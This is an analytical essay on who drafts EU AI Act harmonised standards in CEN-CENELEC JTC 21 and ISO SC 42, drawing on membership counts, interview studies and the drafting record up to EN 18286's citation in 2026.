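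An engineer on a standards committee may likewise start writing in the usual style of standards. That would make engineers' and lawyers' clauses look more alike than their emails or technical reports do. But Martínez and colleagues measured sentence structure, which is a poor guide to loopholes because a limit can be exact even in a convoluted sentence, and a plain sentence can let a company do whatever it considers appropriate.

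They also tested whether editing makes laws convoluted. In half of the first experiment's tasks, participants wrote a draft and then received extra details to add. This made no significant difference to centre-embedding. But each participant revised their own text only once, whereas many people change a standards committee's shared draft, and some of them want an exception for themselves.

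## Counting who sits on the committees

The researchers who ran those experiments knew what training each participant had, but outsiders studying a real committee must first find out who is on it. JTC 21 publishes no member list. The best-known count is in *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying. The report found that most participants worked for companies or consultancies. The European Commission at first agreed that industry had a majority, but later cited a survey in which industry did not.

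### 143 people, mostly from LinkedIn

The group searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and listed people who said they took part in the committee's work. It added people whom others clearly described as participants, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages. The group then sorted the resulting 143 names by employer.

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
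| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together account for 78 people, or 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, usually as their firm's only participant. Nearly a quarter worked for American companies, and Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each.

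The list had 143 names, but the Commission counted more than 200 registered experts on the committee. If there were exactly 200 and all 143 names were correct, industry's share would be 78 / 200 = 39% if none of the 57 missing people worked for a corporation or consultancy, and 135 / 200 = 68% if all of them did. The search therefore can't establish that industry had a majority.

The search may have found too many consultants, because they can attract clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while civil servants have less to gain. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, sees no reason to assume that some kinds of member are more likely than others to mention the committee online.

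Better evidence comes from the few countries that publish the membership of their national AI committees, which decide how each country votes. The same report found that more than half the members of the French, British and Dutch committees came from industry. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. These figures don't depend on what people choose to put on LinkedIn, but they cover only three countries, and JTC 21's working groups could have a different mix.

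### Two official answers

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, dated 8 January 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", though it had no official figures at the time. When the European Ombudsman later asked for statistics, the Commission cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched on 14 March 2025. The Commission reported that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts, but did not give the number of replies or the size of each group. The full results are on CEN-CENELEC's online platform, which outsiders cannot open.

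Some groups may have answered the questionnaire more often than others, which is one explanation likelier than a change in membership between January and March. Suppose 110 of 200 experts come from industry. If 30% of them and 60% of the other 90 answer, 33 industry experts and 54 others reply. Industry then makes up 55% of the committee but 38% of the respondents. A gap like this is plausible because a trade union representative chairs the task group, and people who worry about corporate dominance had more reason to reply.

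The two counts may also have classified consultants differently, which could produce different majorities from the same people. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with corporations, but a self-employed consultant might well tick "independent" on a questionnaire. In the group's own sample, academia, civil society and "everyone else" add up to 65 people. If everyone in the last category worked for public authorities or for themselves, only seven of the 24 consultants would have to call themselves independent to bring the total to 72 out of 143, a majority.

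A consultant's independence depends on who is paying. Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whom they represent, so neither count can show which consultants are independent.

### Seats, hours and line managers

Headcounts also count someone who drafts every week the same as someone who rarely attends. If 90 industry experts each work ten hours a month and 110 others each work four, industry has 45% of the seats but 67% of the hours. An officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow its work and that "maximum five" write the standards. If other committees are similar, the full membership is a poor guide to who drafts the text.

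Companies can usually afford more hours of committee work. The EU funds four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers, but the European Commission puts their combined grants at an average of about €4.2 million a year, which covers standards work on every subject. Their involvement in AI standards varies. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, while the environmental organisation ECOS seems mainly to monitor the work.

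A company with branches in several European countries can join the standards body in each, and so have staff in several national delegations. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries expressed very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they "all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, recalled an expert defending a comment from another country's expert who worked for the same company. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although heads of delegation must present their national committee's position.

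This testimony fits Büthe and Mattli's finding that speaking with a single voice brings influence, but it can't show how common the practice is. The account of the seven colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the group's own count, in which no company had more than four current employees. Either the search missed some people, or the meeting was in another committee.

### Employers are not professions

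Even a complete list of employers would not reveal the drafters' professions. Microsoft could send a machine-learning engineer, a lawyer or a full-time standards specialist, and each would count as one corporate representative. A civil society group could send a computer scientist. Researchers would need to know each person's profession and employer to separate the effects of the two.

The committee's own list omits both. The questionnaire covered nationality, gender and the interests people represented, and the Commission does not mention a question about profession.

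Officials have described the committees' membership only in general terms. In January 2025 the European Commission wrote that experts in law and fundamental rights, representing consumers and workers, were "clearly more numerous" than in standards work for other safety laws. This is probably true, but it would take few such experts to exceed earlier numbers, because European standards had previously dealt mainly with product safety, such as whether a toy is flammable. An increase from one human rights lawyer to five would fit the description and still leave lawyers a small minority among 200 experts. The Commission later argued in a reply to the Ombudsman that the work needs "highly technical profiles". That suggests many of the drafters are engineers, but the Commission was describing the work's requirements rather than the committees' actual members.

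A researcher could roughly count members' professions by repeating the LinkedIn search, because profiles often list degrees and previous jobs as well as employers. They would have to decide how to classify mixed careers, such as an engineer who has spent fifteen years as an auditor, and would still miss members who don't mention the committee online.

### What is known about SC 42's officers

More is public about who runs SC 42, the international committee. In early 2025 its chair was a vice president of Huawei's research and development arm, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The conveners of its working groups included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA, and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. A JTC 21 progress chart named the editors of seven ISO/IEC standards, six of whom were corporate representatives. One Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 and also edited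 JTC 21's work on the same subject.

These details matter more than a headcount, because conveners judge whether a working group has reached consensus and editors are responsible for the draft. But they still mostly identify employers rather than training. A vice president for research probably has technical training. The head of Ireland's delegation to JTC 21 was a Microsoft "national standards officer", a standards job that either an engineer or a lawyer could hold. One participant from a non-profit said that some colleagues had worked in standardisation for twenty years and knew the rules by heart. After that long, their committee experience may influence their drafting more than their degrees do.

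SC 42's chair has said that ethicists and legal experts take part in its work, which could be true even if there were only one of each. The chair and conveners described by Corporate Europe Observatory work for companies or as consultants, and it doesn't identify any of them as an ethicist or a lawyer. Sources who had worked in both committees also described the international one as almost exclusively Big Tech, but technology companies employ ethicists and lawyers too, so the chair could still be right. Having these experts on the committee is little evidence that they influence it unless some of them edit standards or convene working groups, and the published details don't show that any do.

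### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In May 2025 the campaign group asked the Commission to disclose the employers of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of the working group writing the quality management standard. The Commission answered in August that it held no such documents. By then the group had complained to the European Ombudsman (case 2025/1974/MIK). The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It suggested rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups.

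The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked how many members represented each kind of interest and asked to inspect a list of their names and affiliations.

The legal dispute was over a 2024 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, which found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. In February 2026 the European Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the judgment doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It also argued that releasing these would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. But that April, Anjinho pointed out in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency,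 inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had not ruled on such documents or on lists of participants.

The Commission also rejected applying the expert-group rules to the committee, because members would have to declare that they have no conflict of interest. That would exclude employees of AI companies and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a reasonable objection to the conflict-of-interest rule but a weak one to publishing affiliations, because disclosure excludes nobody. The Commission said only that somebody would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model. It had earlier cited data protection as a reason not to publish the list of members, but a table of totals by employer and profession would not need to name anyone.

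The confidentiality rule is narrower than the campaign group's report suggests. The report quotes a commitment to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". In the fuller version that the European Commission quotes, this applies when someone uses information received in the process that is not in the official minutes, unless they have consent. The rule seems intended to stop people from attributing remarks to one another, and it doesn't prevent members from advertising their own participation. In practice some members are more cautious, and one told the campaign group that they could not even discuss who was on the committee.

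Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, and found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use its available means to get these bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. The European Ombudsman publicised the request two days later, but it is not binding, so CEN and CENELEC can still keep their members' affiliations private.

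The Commission's request for AI standards already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have ensured "appropriate representation", and the Commission could ask for totals by employer and profession in those reports. It has also proposed a new regulation on European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*), to which legislators could add a duty to publish these totals.

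JTC 21 is still drafting standards. A standard that will help determine how companies test AI systems for bias opened for public comment in October 2026, according to Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (2026).

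## What committee members say in interviews

Committee members can describe what happens when an engineer and a lawyer disagree about a clause, which a membership list can't show. Researchers have asked them in three studies, with 73 interviews in all.

Only one of the three studies sorted its interviewees by background. For *A peek into European standards making for AI* (2024), Gornet and Herman interviewed 16 JTC 21 experts and attended meetings to learn how the committee organises its work, whether AI standards differ from other standards, and whether all experts have the same experience of drafting. Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), lists the interviewees' backgrounds. Six had a background in computer science and five in "governance", meaning the standards process itself. The other five came under "humanities", which covers lawyers and philosophers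 but also representatives of consumer groups and trade unions, so it mixes profession with employer. Ten of the 16 took part through France's standards body.

Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 people for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*. They asked whether existing standards suit advanced AI and whether standards bodies are the right organisations to fill the gaps, using bias in large language models as a test case. They included people from rival organisations, and from companies and governments that use standards, because people who write standards have an interest in their own organisation writing more.

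The smallest study, *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), concerns civil society. Galvagna interviewed seven people in spring 2022 for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and held a workshop for civil society organisations with little experience of standards. She examined how JTC 21 handled vague terms in the draft AI Act and what helped or hindered civil society members. The committee had only just started work at the time. The interviewees spoke under their own names, which may have made them more guarded than Gornet's anonymous interviewees.

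### Turning values into procedures

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, so someone has to decide what level is appropriate. Ansgar Koene, who worked on AI ethics at Ernst & Young and led a JTC 21 working group, told Galvagna that the experts "dance around" such questions and feel they "do not have the right" to set norms for society. Instead, they specify which steps a provider must take and what it must document, and leave any threshold to public authorities.

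David Filip, of Huawei's research centre in Ireland, said a committee can work out how to reduce the number of workers a machine kills, but cannot settle trade-offs between rights, such as how much privacy a worker should give up to avoid an injury.

James Davenport, a professor of computer science and mathematics, gave the example of hiring software. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply and the software shortlists ten people. It could pick eight men and two women, in proportion to the applicants, or five of each. Davenport pointed out that neither UK nor EU law specifies which is right, but the program has to be given a rule. A committee could borrow the American four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's as a sign of possible discrimination. The proportional list passes because it selects 10% of each group, while the equal list fails because it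 selects 25% of the women but only 6.25% of the men. However, one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a standard following this rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK, so an international committee could not simply adopt it for everyone.

Roberts and Ziosi found that international committees also fall back on procedure, where members have to argue their disagreements on technical grounds. A member who thinks a hiring tool is unfair, for example, has to say that it is inaccurate or that its developer skipped a step. One interviewee said that discussions tend to focus on what counts as a "proper procedure" and leave the ethical question unresolved. A 2021 ISO/IEC report on bias treats it as a type of accuracy problem and does not deal directly with fairness.

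Accuracy is easier to measure than fairness, but defining fairness as equal accuracy across groups can let a biased tool pass. A tool trained on a company's past hiring decisions might predict those decisions equally well for men and women and still reproduce the company's preference for men. Two assessors could agree that the tool is accurate for both groups without either considering whether it is fair.

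Interviewees from different professions seem to want to leave hard decisions out of standards, though for different reasons. An industry expert told Gornet that people in IT believe "ethics cannot be standardised" because it isn't tangible. A consumer representative also opposed standardising fundamental rights, but because they thought only democratically adopted laws should define them. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented European trade unions, told Galvagna that uniform rules might leave some workers worse off, and preferred standards that encourage employers and workers to negotiate.

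### Why one standard may repeat the law

Gornet expects this caution to lead back to where the EU started, with ethics charters full of principles such as fairness and transparency. The EU turned some of those principles into legal duties and asked JTC 21 to make the duties technical. At the time of the interviews, the committee planned to cover most of the requested topics in a single "AI trustworthiness framework". The same text had to apply to a hiring tool and a border-control system, so its drafters could hardly choose figures that suited only one of them. They settled on "high-level requirements", which one interviewee placed somewhere between the law and "ultra-technical stuff".

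The drafters also had little time, and most of those with an IT background had never written a harmonised standard. They could add detail to the Act's duties but not change them, and one admitted, "We don't know how far we are allowed to hold the pen". Gornet therefore warned in late 2024 that the framework might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. This explanation rests mostly on the breadth of the text, the deadline and the legal constraints, which would affect a committee of any profession. The drafts themselves are a better test of Gornet's forecast.

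### Who wants numbers

Gornet found one difference that seems to come from profession. Computer scientists wanted standards to contain as many technical elements as possible, so that companies could not exploit loopholes. Many industry experts wanted companies to choose their own thresholds. Some civil society members wanted companies to be transparent about their choices, which also lets companies set the thresholds.

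But the computer scientists who argued for technical detail came mostly from universities, so their employer could explain their view just as well as their training does. One industry expert, who seems to have a technical background, said that the field is not advanced enough for precise requirements. That answer is closer to those of other industry experts than to those of the academics, though one person's answer can't settle whether employer or training matters more.

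Industry experts also disagreed among themselves. "There is industry and industry", said one from a small firm, explaining that small companies generally prefer specific instructions. Cost could explain this preference, since a small firm can't easily afford to work out what a vague clause requires.

The technologists in Galvagna's study were much more reluctant than Gornet's computer scientists to specify thresholds, but the two groups may not disagree. A standard can define how to measure an error rate without setting a maximum. An academic told Gornet that industry experts resist even defining the measurement, arguing that the metrics are immature. They may be right, or they may find the argument convenient. Knowing whether their companies use the same metrics internally would help in judging which.

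Companies also choose which profession to send. One interviewee's company sends full-time standards specialists, who cover several technologies and get technical knowledge from colleagues. Other companies pick an engineer or a machine-learning researcher to lead a single standard that matters to the business. A standard led by an engineer might therefore contain more technical detail because the company cared about the subject, rather than because an engineer wrote it.

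### Learning to write like a committee

Committee work also changes how people write. One of Gornet's interviewees recalled that a veteran responded to an early draft with hundreds of comments on grammar, typing errors and ISO's house style. "You imitate a lot", the interviewee said of learning to draft. Another stopped citing sources after being warned that opponents would search them for flaws. These accounts agree with the experiments on legalese, in which the type of document affected how people wrote their sentences, regardless of their training.

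The content of the work may matter even more than the style. One JTC 21 expert said they used their legal knowledge of the AI Act more often than their technical knowledge of AI. Another said that writing high-level requirements was "not our job", and Gornet found that several computer scientists doubted they were entitled to write them. Some grew bored with long discussions of wording, which fits what Büthe heard about young engineers leaving in frustration.

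Staying on a committee is easier with a company's support. Large companies pay for their experts' time and travel, and may give them a team of colleagues. Academics often work alone, apply repeatedly for travel grants and get no public credit, since standards do not name their authors. One academic told Gornet about following two online meetings at once on two computers. Academics may have the technical knowledge to propose a test but not the time to defend it through several rounds of comments.

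Civil society groups also have trouble getting in. To follow JTC 21 as a liaison organisation, a group needs representatives in at least four member countries, and fewer than a quarter of the groups Galvagna surveyed had them. None of the surveyed groups met the conditions for EU funding, which include mandates from organisations in two-thirds of member states. There are also obstacles besides money and eligibility. Chiara Giovannini, of the consumer organisation ANEC, asked a coalition of 15 groups working on AI policy how to reword the Act's ambiguous requirements, and none replied.

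One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, so a newcomer who joins at the start of an 18-month project may not be comfortable with the process until after the project ends.

Interviewees in all three studies said that wider participation slows agreement. This is partly because some newcomers can't attend regularly, and others arrive late and reopen questions that the group had almost settled. Filip, who made the same point to Galvagna, thought the benefits outweighed the lost time. Experienced members can also cause delays, sometimes on purpose. One of Gornet's interviewees said that anyone who wants to block a standard can spend three hours on a paragraph until the other experts give up. None of the studies measured either kind of delay, so we can't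 tell from them which takes more time.

### Whose words went in

Interviewees seldom connect a passage to the profession of the person who proposed it. Koene, who also chaired an IEEE group writing a standard on algorithmic bias, gives the clearest example. He told Galvagna that participants without a computing background prompted two annexes the standard would not otherwise have included, one on how ideas of bias vary between cultures and one on different countries' legal approaches. Social scientists also led the effort to identify who might be affected, and found groups beyond those with specific legal protection. People from other disciplines widened what this standard covered, but an annex on cultural differences does not necessarily make its requirements stricter or easier to check.

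Other contributions left little trace in the text. Saint-Aubin commented on a 60-page standard and found the unions' suggestions in a single footnote. Giovannini recalled six years of consumer input that changed one line. A footnote may be close to the normal result for a single contributor rather than a sign of exclusion, since Filip said that even industry technologists are "lucky" if one to three of their lines survive the editing.

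Giovannini also described a case in which the drafters did choose a number. For a European standard on lifts, a group made up mainly of representatives of five dominant manufacturers set a level of colour contrast for the buttons. The level was measurable but too low for visually impaired people, and the European Commission declined to cite the standard in the Official Journal because it failed the accessibility requirements.

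Gornet's interviewees come closest to tracing specific wording to the people who proposed it when they discuss definitions. An academic complained that ISO's AI vocabulary limits "transparency" to a system's outputs, which suits companies that don't want to give outsiders access to the system itself. The same person said that a standard on data quality defines representativeness circularly, as the number of representative elements in a dataset. These are serious defects in texts that an assessor might have to apply. But the academic inferred the motive from who benefits, and did not identify who had proposed the wording.

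Two interviewees gave different explanations for the lack of thresholds in ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard. One said that a standard should not depend on technologies or practices that may become obsolete, so this one has companies set their own performance requirements and prove that they meet them. The other, an academic, blamed industry's role as the main drafter. Both could be right, and either explanation is consistent with the finished text.

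That academic also described seven colleagues from different countries objecting to a proposal within ten seconds. Corporate Europe Observatory's report tells a very similar story, so both may describe the same event. But other interviewees told Gornet they had seen such behaviour, and some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large companies influence several national committees at once. The practice is probably real, but a few vocal critics may make it seem more common than it is. Gornet suspected that interviewees of every kind used the interviews partly to promote their own positions.

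The head of a small company gave the most direct account of a personal motive, explaining that if the document defined a concept in the company's own terms, its sales staff could point to the definition and say, "It's a good thing my product does exactly that." This motive reflects business interest more than training.

To find out which profession added which words, a researcher would need to match the committee's comment records with each contributor's background, then interview the contributors about why they made their changes. One academic suggested to Gornet that standards should name their contributors, as scientific articles do. Another expert objected that a standard should represent a whole sector rather than individuals' opinions.

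### Who should write the missing numbers

The studies agree that the committees leave many of the hardest choices open, but they differ on who should make them. Roberts and Ziosi want standards bodies to concentrate on "trailing-edge" matters, which are well-established problems that suit general procedures. More agile organisations, such as MLCommons and government AI safety institutes, would handle "leading-edge" matters by writing detailed tests to accompany the standards. This division would suit a technology that changes faster than a committee can reach consensus.

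They oppose replacing the standards bodies altogether, partly because companies have little incentive to agree on robust safety standards without outside pressure. The same problem could affect the division of labour they propose. If a standard requires only that a developer test for bias, and an industry consortium writes the test, the consortium decides how demanding the standard is.

Gornet would keep the detail in standards but write them for particular sectors, where drafters know what a system does and which errors matter. That should make precise requirements easier to agree on. It would also take many more drafters, but one of her interviewees estimated that only about fifteen people were active across all of JTC 21's working groups.

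Galvagna suggests that the European Commission could write its own specifications, or that a new benchmarking institute could decide how to measure risks to fundamental rights and how much risk is acceptable. The study also recommends more grants for civil society experts, EU funding for more kinds of organisation, and a central hub to train newcomers and pass on their views. These measures would bring in people who notice different problems, as such people did in Koene's group, but might not produce a threshold. Davenport doubted that civil society members could help interpret terms such as "acceptable" risk before lawmakers had defined them. Giovannini thought policymakers should either pay for far more public-interest representation or stop using standards to carry out public policy.

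## The drafting record of ISO and European committees

Committee members can seldom say which profession was responsible for a passage in a standard, but the drafting record does show which texts met a legal test and which ones drafters had to rewrite. The European Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard that SC 42 produced in 2023, for use under the AI Act, and JTC 21's own drafts later faced the same scrutiny. The committee keeps its working documents private, so most of this record comes from official replies, catalogue entries and a newsletter from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

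### What ISO/IEC 42001 makes an organisation do

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10, whose headings match those in ISO's standards for quality and information security.

- Clause 4 (context): the organisation works out who has a stake in its AI systems and which of its activities the management system will cover.
- Clause 5 (leadership): top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
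- Clause 6 (planning): the organisation sets objectives and defines how it will assess risks, treat them, and assess its systems' effects on individuals and society.
- Clause 7 (support): it provides resources, competent staff and documentation.
- Clause 8 (operation): it carries out the assessments it planned and keeps the results.
- Clause 9 (performance evaluation): it monitors the system, audits itself and has management review the findings.
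- Clause 10 (improvement): it corrects failures and their causes.

An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to justify any it leaves out. One control requires the organisation to document how it will verify and validate its AI systems, but lets it choose the criteria. The standard sets no maximum error rate or other level of safety that a product must meet.

Suppose a company's hiring software wrongly rejects 8% of qualified applicants, and its managers have set a limit of 10%. If they test the software, record the result and review it every year, an auditor could find every clause satisfied. A competitor with a 2% limit and a 3% error rate would have missed its target, although its software is much better. Two auditors would probably agree about both companies, so many of the requirements are measurable, but they don't measure how safe the software is.

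### Two meanings of risk

ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which in ISO's management standards means a good or bad effect on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it aims to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights.

Suppose the hiring software wrongly rejects 200 disabled applicants a year. Fixing it would cost 300,000 euros. The company plans to replace the software in three years and expects to lose 150,000 euros to complaints and lost customers before then. A company with purely financial objectives would therefore leave the software alone. Under the Act's definition, the harm is what happens to the rejected applicants, regardless of what the repair costs.

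The impact assessment in clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers these people, and the organisation has to consider the results when it assesses risk. Its objectives may also include fairness. But management decides how much weight to give the results and approves any remaining risk, so the company has much the same freedom as it would under a discretion clause.

The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, the Act's quality-management duty, because it found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concept of risk and the purpose of their management systems. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, identified a similar gap in a 2024 brief on harmonised standards for the Act. The brief contrasted international standards that deal with risks to organisations with the Act's concern for risks to people.

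This mismatch stems from the ISO directives, which give every management-system standard the same structure and core definitions, including the definition of risk. Engineers or ethicists would have started from the same definition as the management-system specialists who worked on ISO/IEC 42001. The specialists' profession still influenced the text, because its members had developed the shared template before the project began. SC 42 was writing for any organisation in any country, and it finished before the EU had adopted the Act, so the Commission's ruling does not mean that the committee did poor work.

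### What the Commission checks

CEN-CENELEC and the Commission have an agreed checklist for assessing harmonised standards. Outside consultants often apply it, but for AI the Commission relies on its own officials. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the criteria include these:

- The standard should fit EU law, without interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably.
- Its wording should leave "no room for arbitrary choices".
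- Its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in a way that others can verify objectively.
- Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company.

These criteria favour measurable clauses, but they can be hard to satisfy together. The Act, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy. "The system shall be appropriately accurate" repeats the law and leaves the level undefined. "Qualified engineers shall test the system" regulates the company's staff. "The error rate shall not exceed 5%" is clear, but an official might object that it interprets the word "appropriate", and 5% could be too strict for one system and too lax for another. The safest clause may prescribe how to measure the error rate and require the provider to report it, without setting a maximum. The checklist gives JTC 21's drafters some reason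 for the uncertainty they described to Gornet.

Even a numerical limit may not give reproducible verdicts. Suppose a standard allows 50 errors in 1,000 randomly chosen cases, and a system's true error rate is exactly 5%. The system would make between 37 and 63 errors in about 95% of tests, so two competent laboratories that each drew their own cases would reach opposite verdicts about half the time. The standard would need to prescribe a much larger sample or specify how to handle results close to the limit.

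The criterion about product properties also fits Article 17 badly. The article requires a provider to set up procedures, assign responsibilities and manage resources, so JTC 21 could hardly have written a standard for it that regulated only the product. The Commission still cited EN 18286, the committee's quality management standard, so it presumably did not apply this criterion strictly. The first harmonised standard for AI is about procedures because the law requires them, and a committee of machine-learning engineers would have had to write about them too.

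### Two requests and two missed deadlines

The Commission's first request, sent in May 2023, gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. JTC 21's general policy was to reuse international standards wherever possible, to save time and avoid divergence. But ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported in September that the committee had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, "due to the specificities of the European context". One was on risk management, and the other was the trustworthiness framework, the broad text that interviewees had described to Gornet.

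With about seven months left before the deadline, the committee had also just approved a new project on quality management, which became EN 18286, and another on conformity assessment. In a progress chart attached to the newsletter, ISO/IEC 42001 was already marked "Will not be harmonised by the EC".

JTC 21 separated from ISO on some subjects but continued to develop a standard for logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, under ISO's lead. One plausible reason is that a risk-management standard depends on the definition of risk, while a log works in much the same way regardless of whose risks it is meant to reveal. The committee separated from ISO on subjects where the legal definitions mattered, which fits an effect of the law better than an effect of profession.

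In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the European Commission's departments and the Joint Research Centre reviewed all the draft harmonised standards against the checklist. The Commission said the main problems were the level of detail in the technical requirements, the relationships between the standards, and their structure and scope. It did not tell the Ombudsman which drafts had which problem, or whether they had too little detail or too much. Too little seems more likely, since Gornet had warned a few months earlier that the trustworthiness framework might largely repeat the law. The committee has since divided that framework into two parts, one for logging, transparency and human oversight and the other for accuracy and robustness. A separate text on accuracy should at least make it easier to specify tests.

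The Commission replaced its request in June 2025. The new deadline was August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides that the JTC 21 secretariat prepared for national governments. (A European Parliament briefing gives August 2025, which would have allowed the committee only about two months.) The committee missed the new deadline as well for nearly all the standards.

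In its slides, the secretariat attributed the delays to the complexity of the subject, the time needed for consensus, and the large number of experts who were new to drafting. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission told a JTC 21 meeting in November 2025 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations could be right. Around 200 people registered for that meeting, but the project on datasets was still asking for contributions.

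The Commission came close to saying officially that the mix of professions mattered. However, it was explaining why the drafts were late, and a shortage of engineers could delay a text without making it vaguer. The Commission also had a reason to prefer this explanation, because another obvious explanation is its own decision to request standards for a law that the EU had not yet adopted.

### Six drafts for a small group

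In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* says that the working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, the committee would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version.

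This procedure gives critics less influence. If a consumer group found a loophole during the enquiry in a draft that most countries support, the committee would normally consider the comment before the formal vote, and a country that disliked the outcome could vote no. Under the exceptional procedure, the loophole could stay in the published standard until the next version. Choosing only experts who are already active also favours people whose employers pay for their time.

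CEN and CENELEC replied that the measure was temporary, that the enquiry remained open to everyone, and that they had consulted the four EU-funded interest organisations. Those organisations may not have agreed, however, and an open enquiry is less useful if nobody has to address the comments before publication. But the Commission can still refuse to cite a standard that has a serious legal gap.

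A small group might also write more precise clauses, because fewer people have to accept each one. But CEN-CENELEC's announcement doesn't name the group's members or describe their professions, so outsiders could not tell whether any change came from the group's size or its members' training.

Around the same time, the Commission began to intervene earlier. In November it said it would assess every requested standard before the public enquiry instead of waiting for the finished text. It had already reviewed the cybersecurity draft and identified improvements the draft needed to qualify as a harmonised standard. The drafters responded with what ETUC calls a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". The Commission's objections can evidently lead to a new text, even if its officials don't write the standards. This case suggests that technical specialists have trouble with the legal test too, although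 a working group's name is only a rough guide to its members' training.

The draft on risk management went through a similar check. In late 2025 its working group was handling more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text and reviewing the scope to clarify which organisations the standard applied to. It finished the draft in December and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). The public enquiry draft, CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May 2026.

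In the clearest case in the record of a deadline removing content from a text, the same group set aside contributions so it could finish sooner. It now plans to use them in a separate catalogue of risks. A catalogue could make the standard harder to evade, since a provider could not easily overlook a listed risk. The group already had material for one, so a lack of interest or expertise is a poor explanation for the omission.

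### What is finished as of December 2026

EN 18286 took a more regular route. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, its public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment as well as the national bodies. The catalogue entry in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a formal vote closed on 11 June, so the committee apparently didn't skip that stage. CEN-CENELEC announced publication on 30 July, and the Commission cited the standard in October.

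By then the EU had postponed the rules that the standard supports. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) lists the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The regulation gave most high-risk systems sixteen more months to comply and gave AI in regulated products twelve more months. Without the postponement, the first set of rules would have applied three days after the announcement of EN 18286 and about ten weeks before its citation. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only given itself more time.

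EN 18286 appears to be the only AI Act standard with legal effect so far. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated on 21 October 2026, describes the rest as still under development and reports that the Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. The table gives the latest publicly recorded stage for the main texts. For several of them, this is a plan from December 2025.

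| Subject | Latest stage on public record |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Public enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Draft, with an enquiry planned for January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Draft, with an enquiry planned for February 2026 |
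| Bias | Public comment opened in October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Redrafting in December 2025 |
| Datasets | Working draft expected by early 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Draft, with an enquiry planned by February 2026 |

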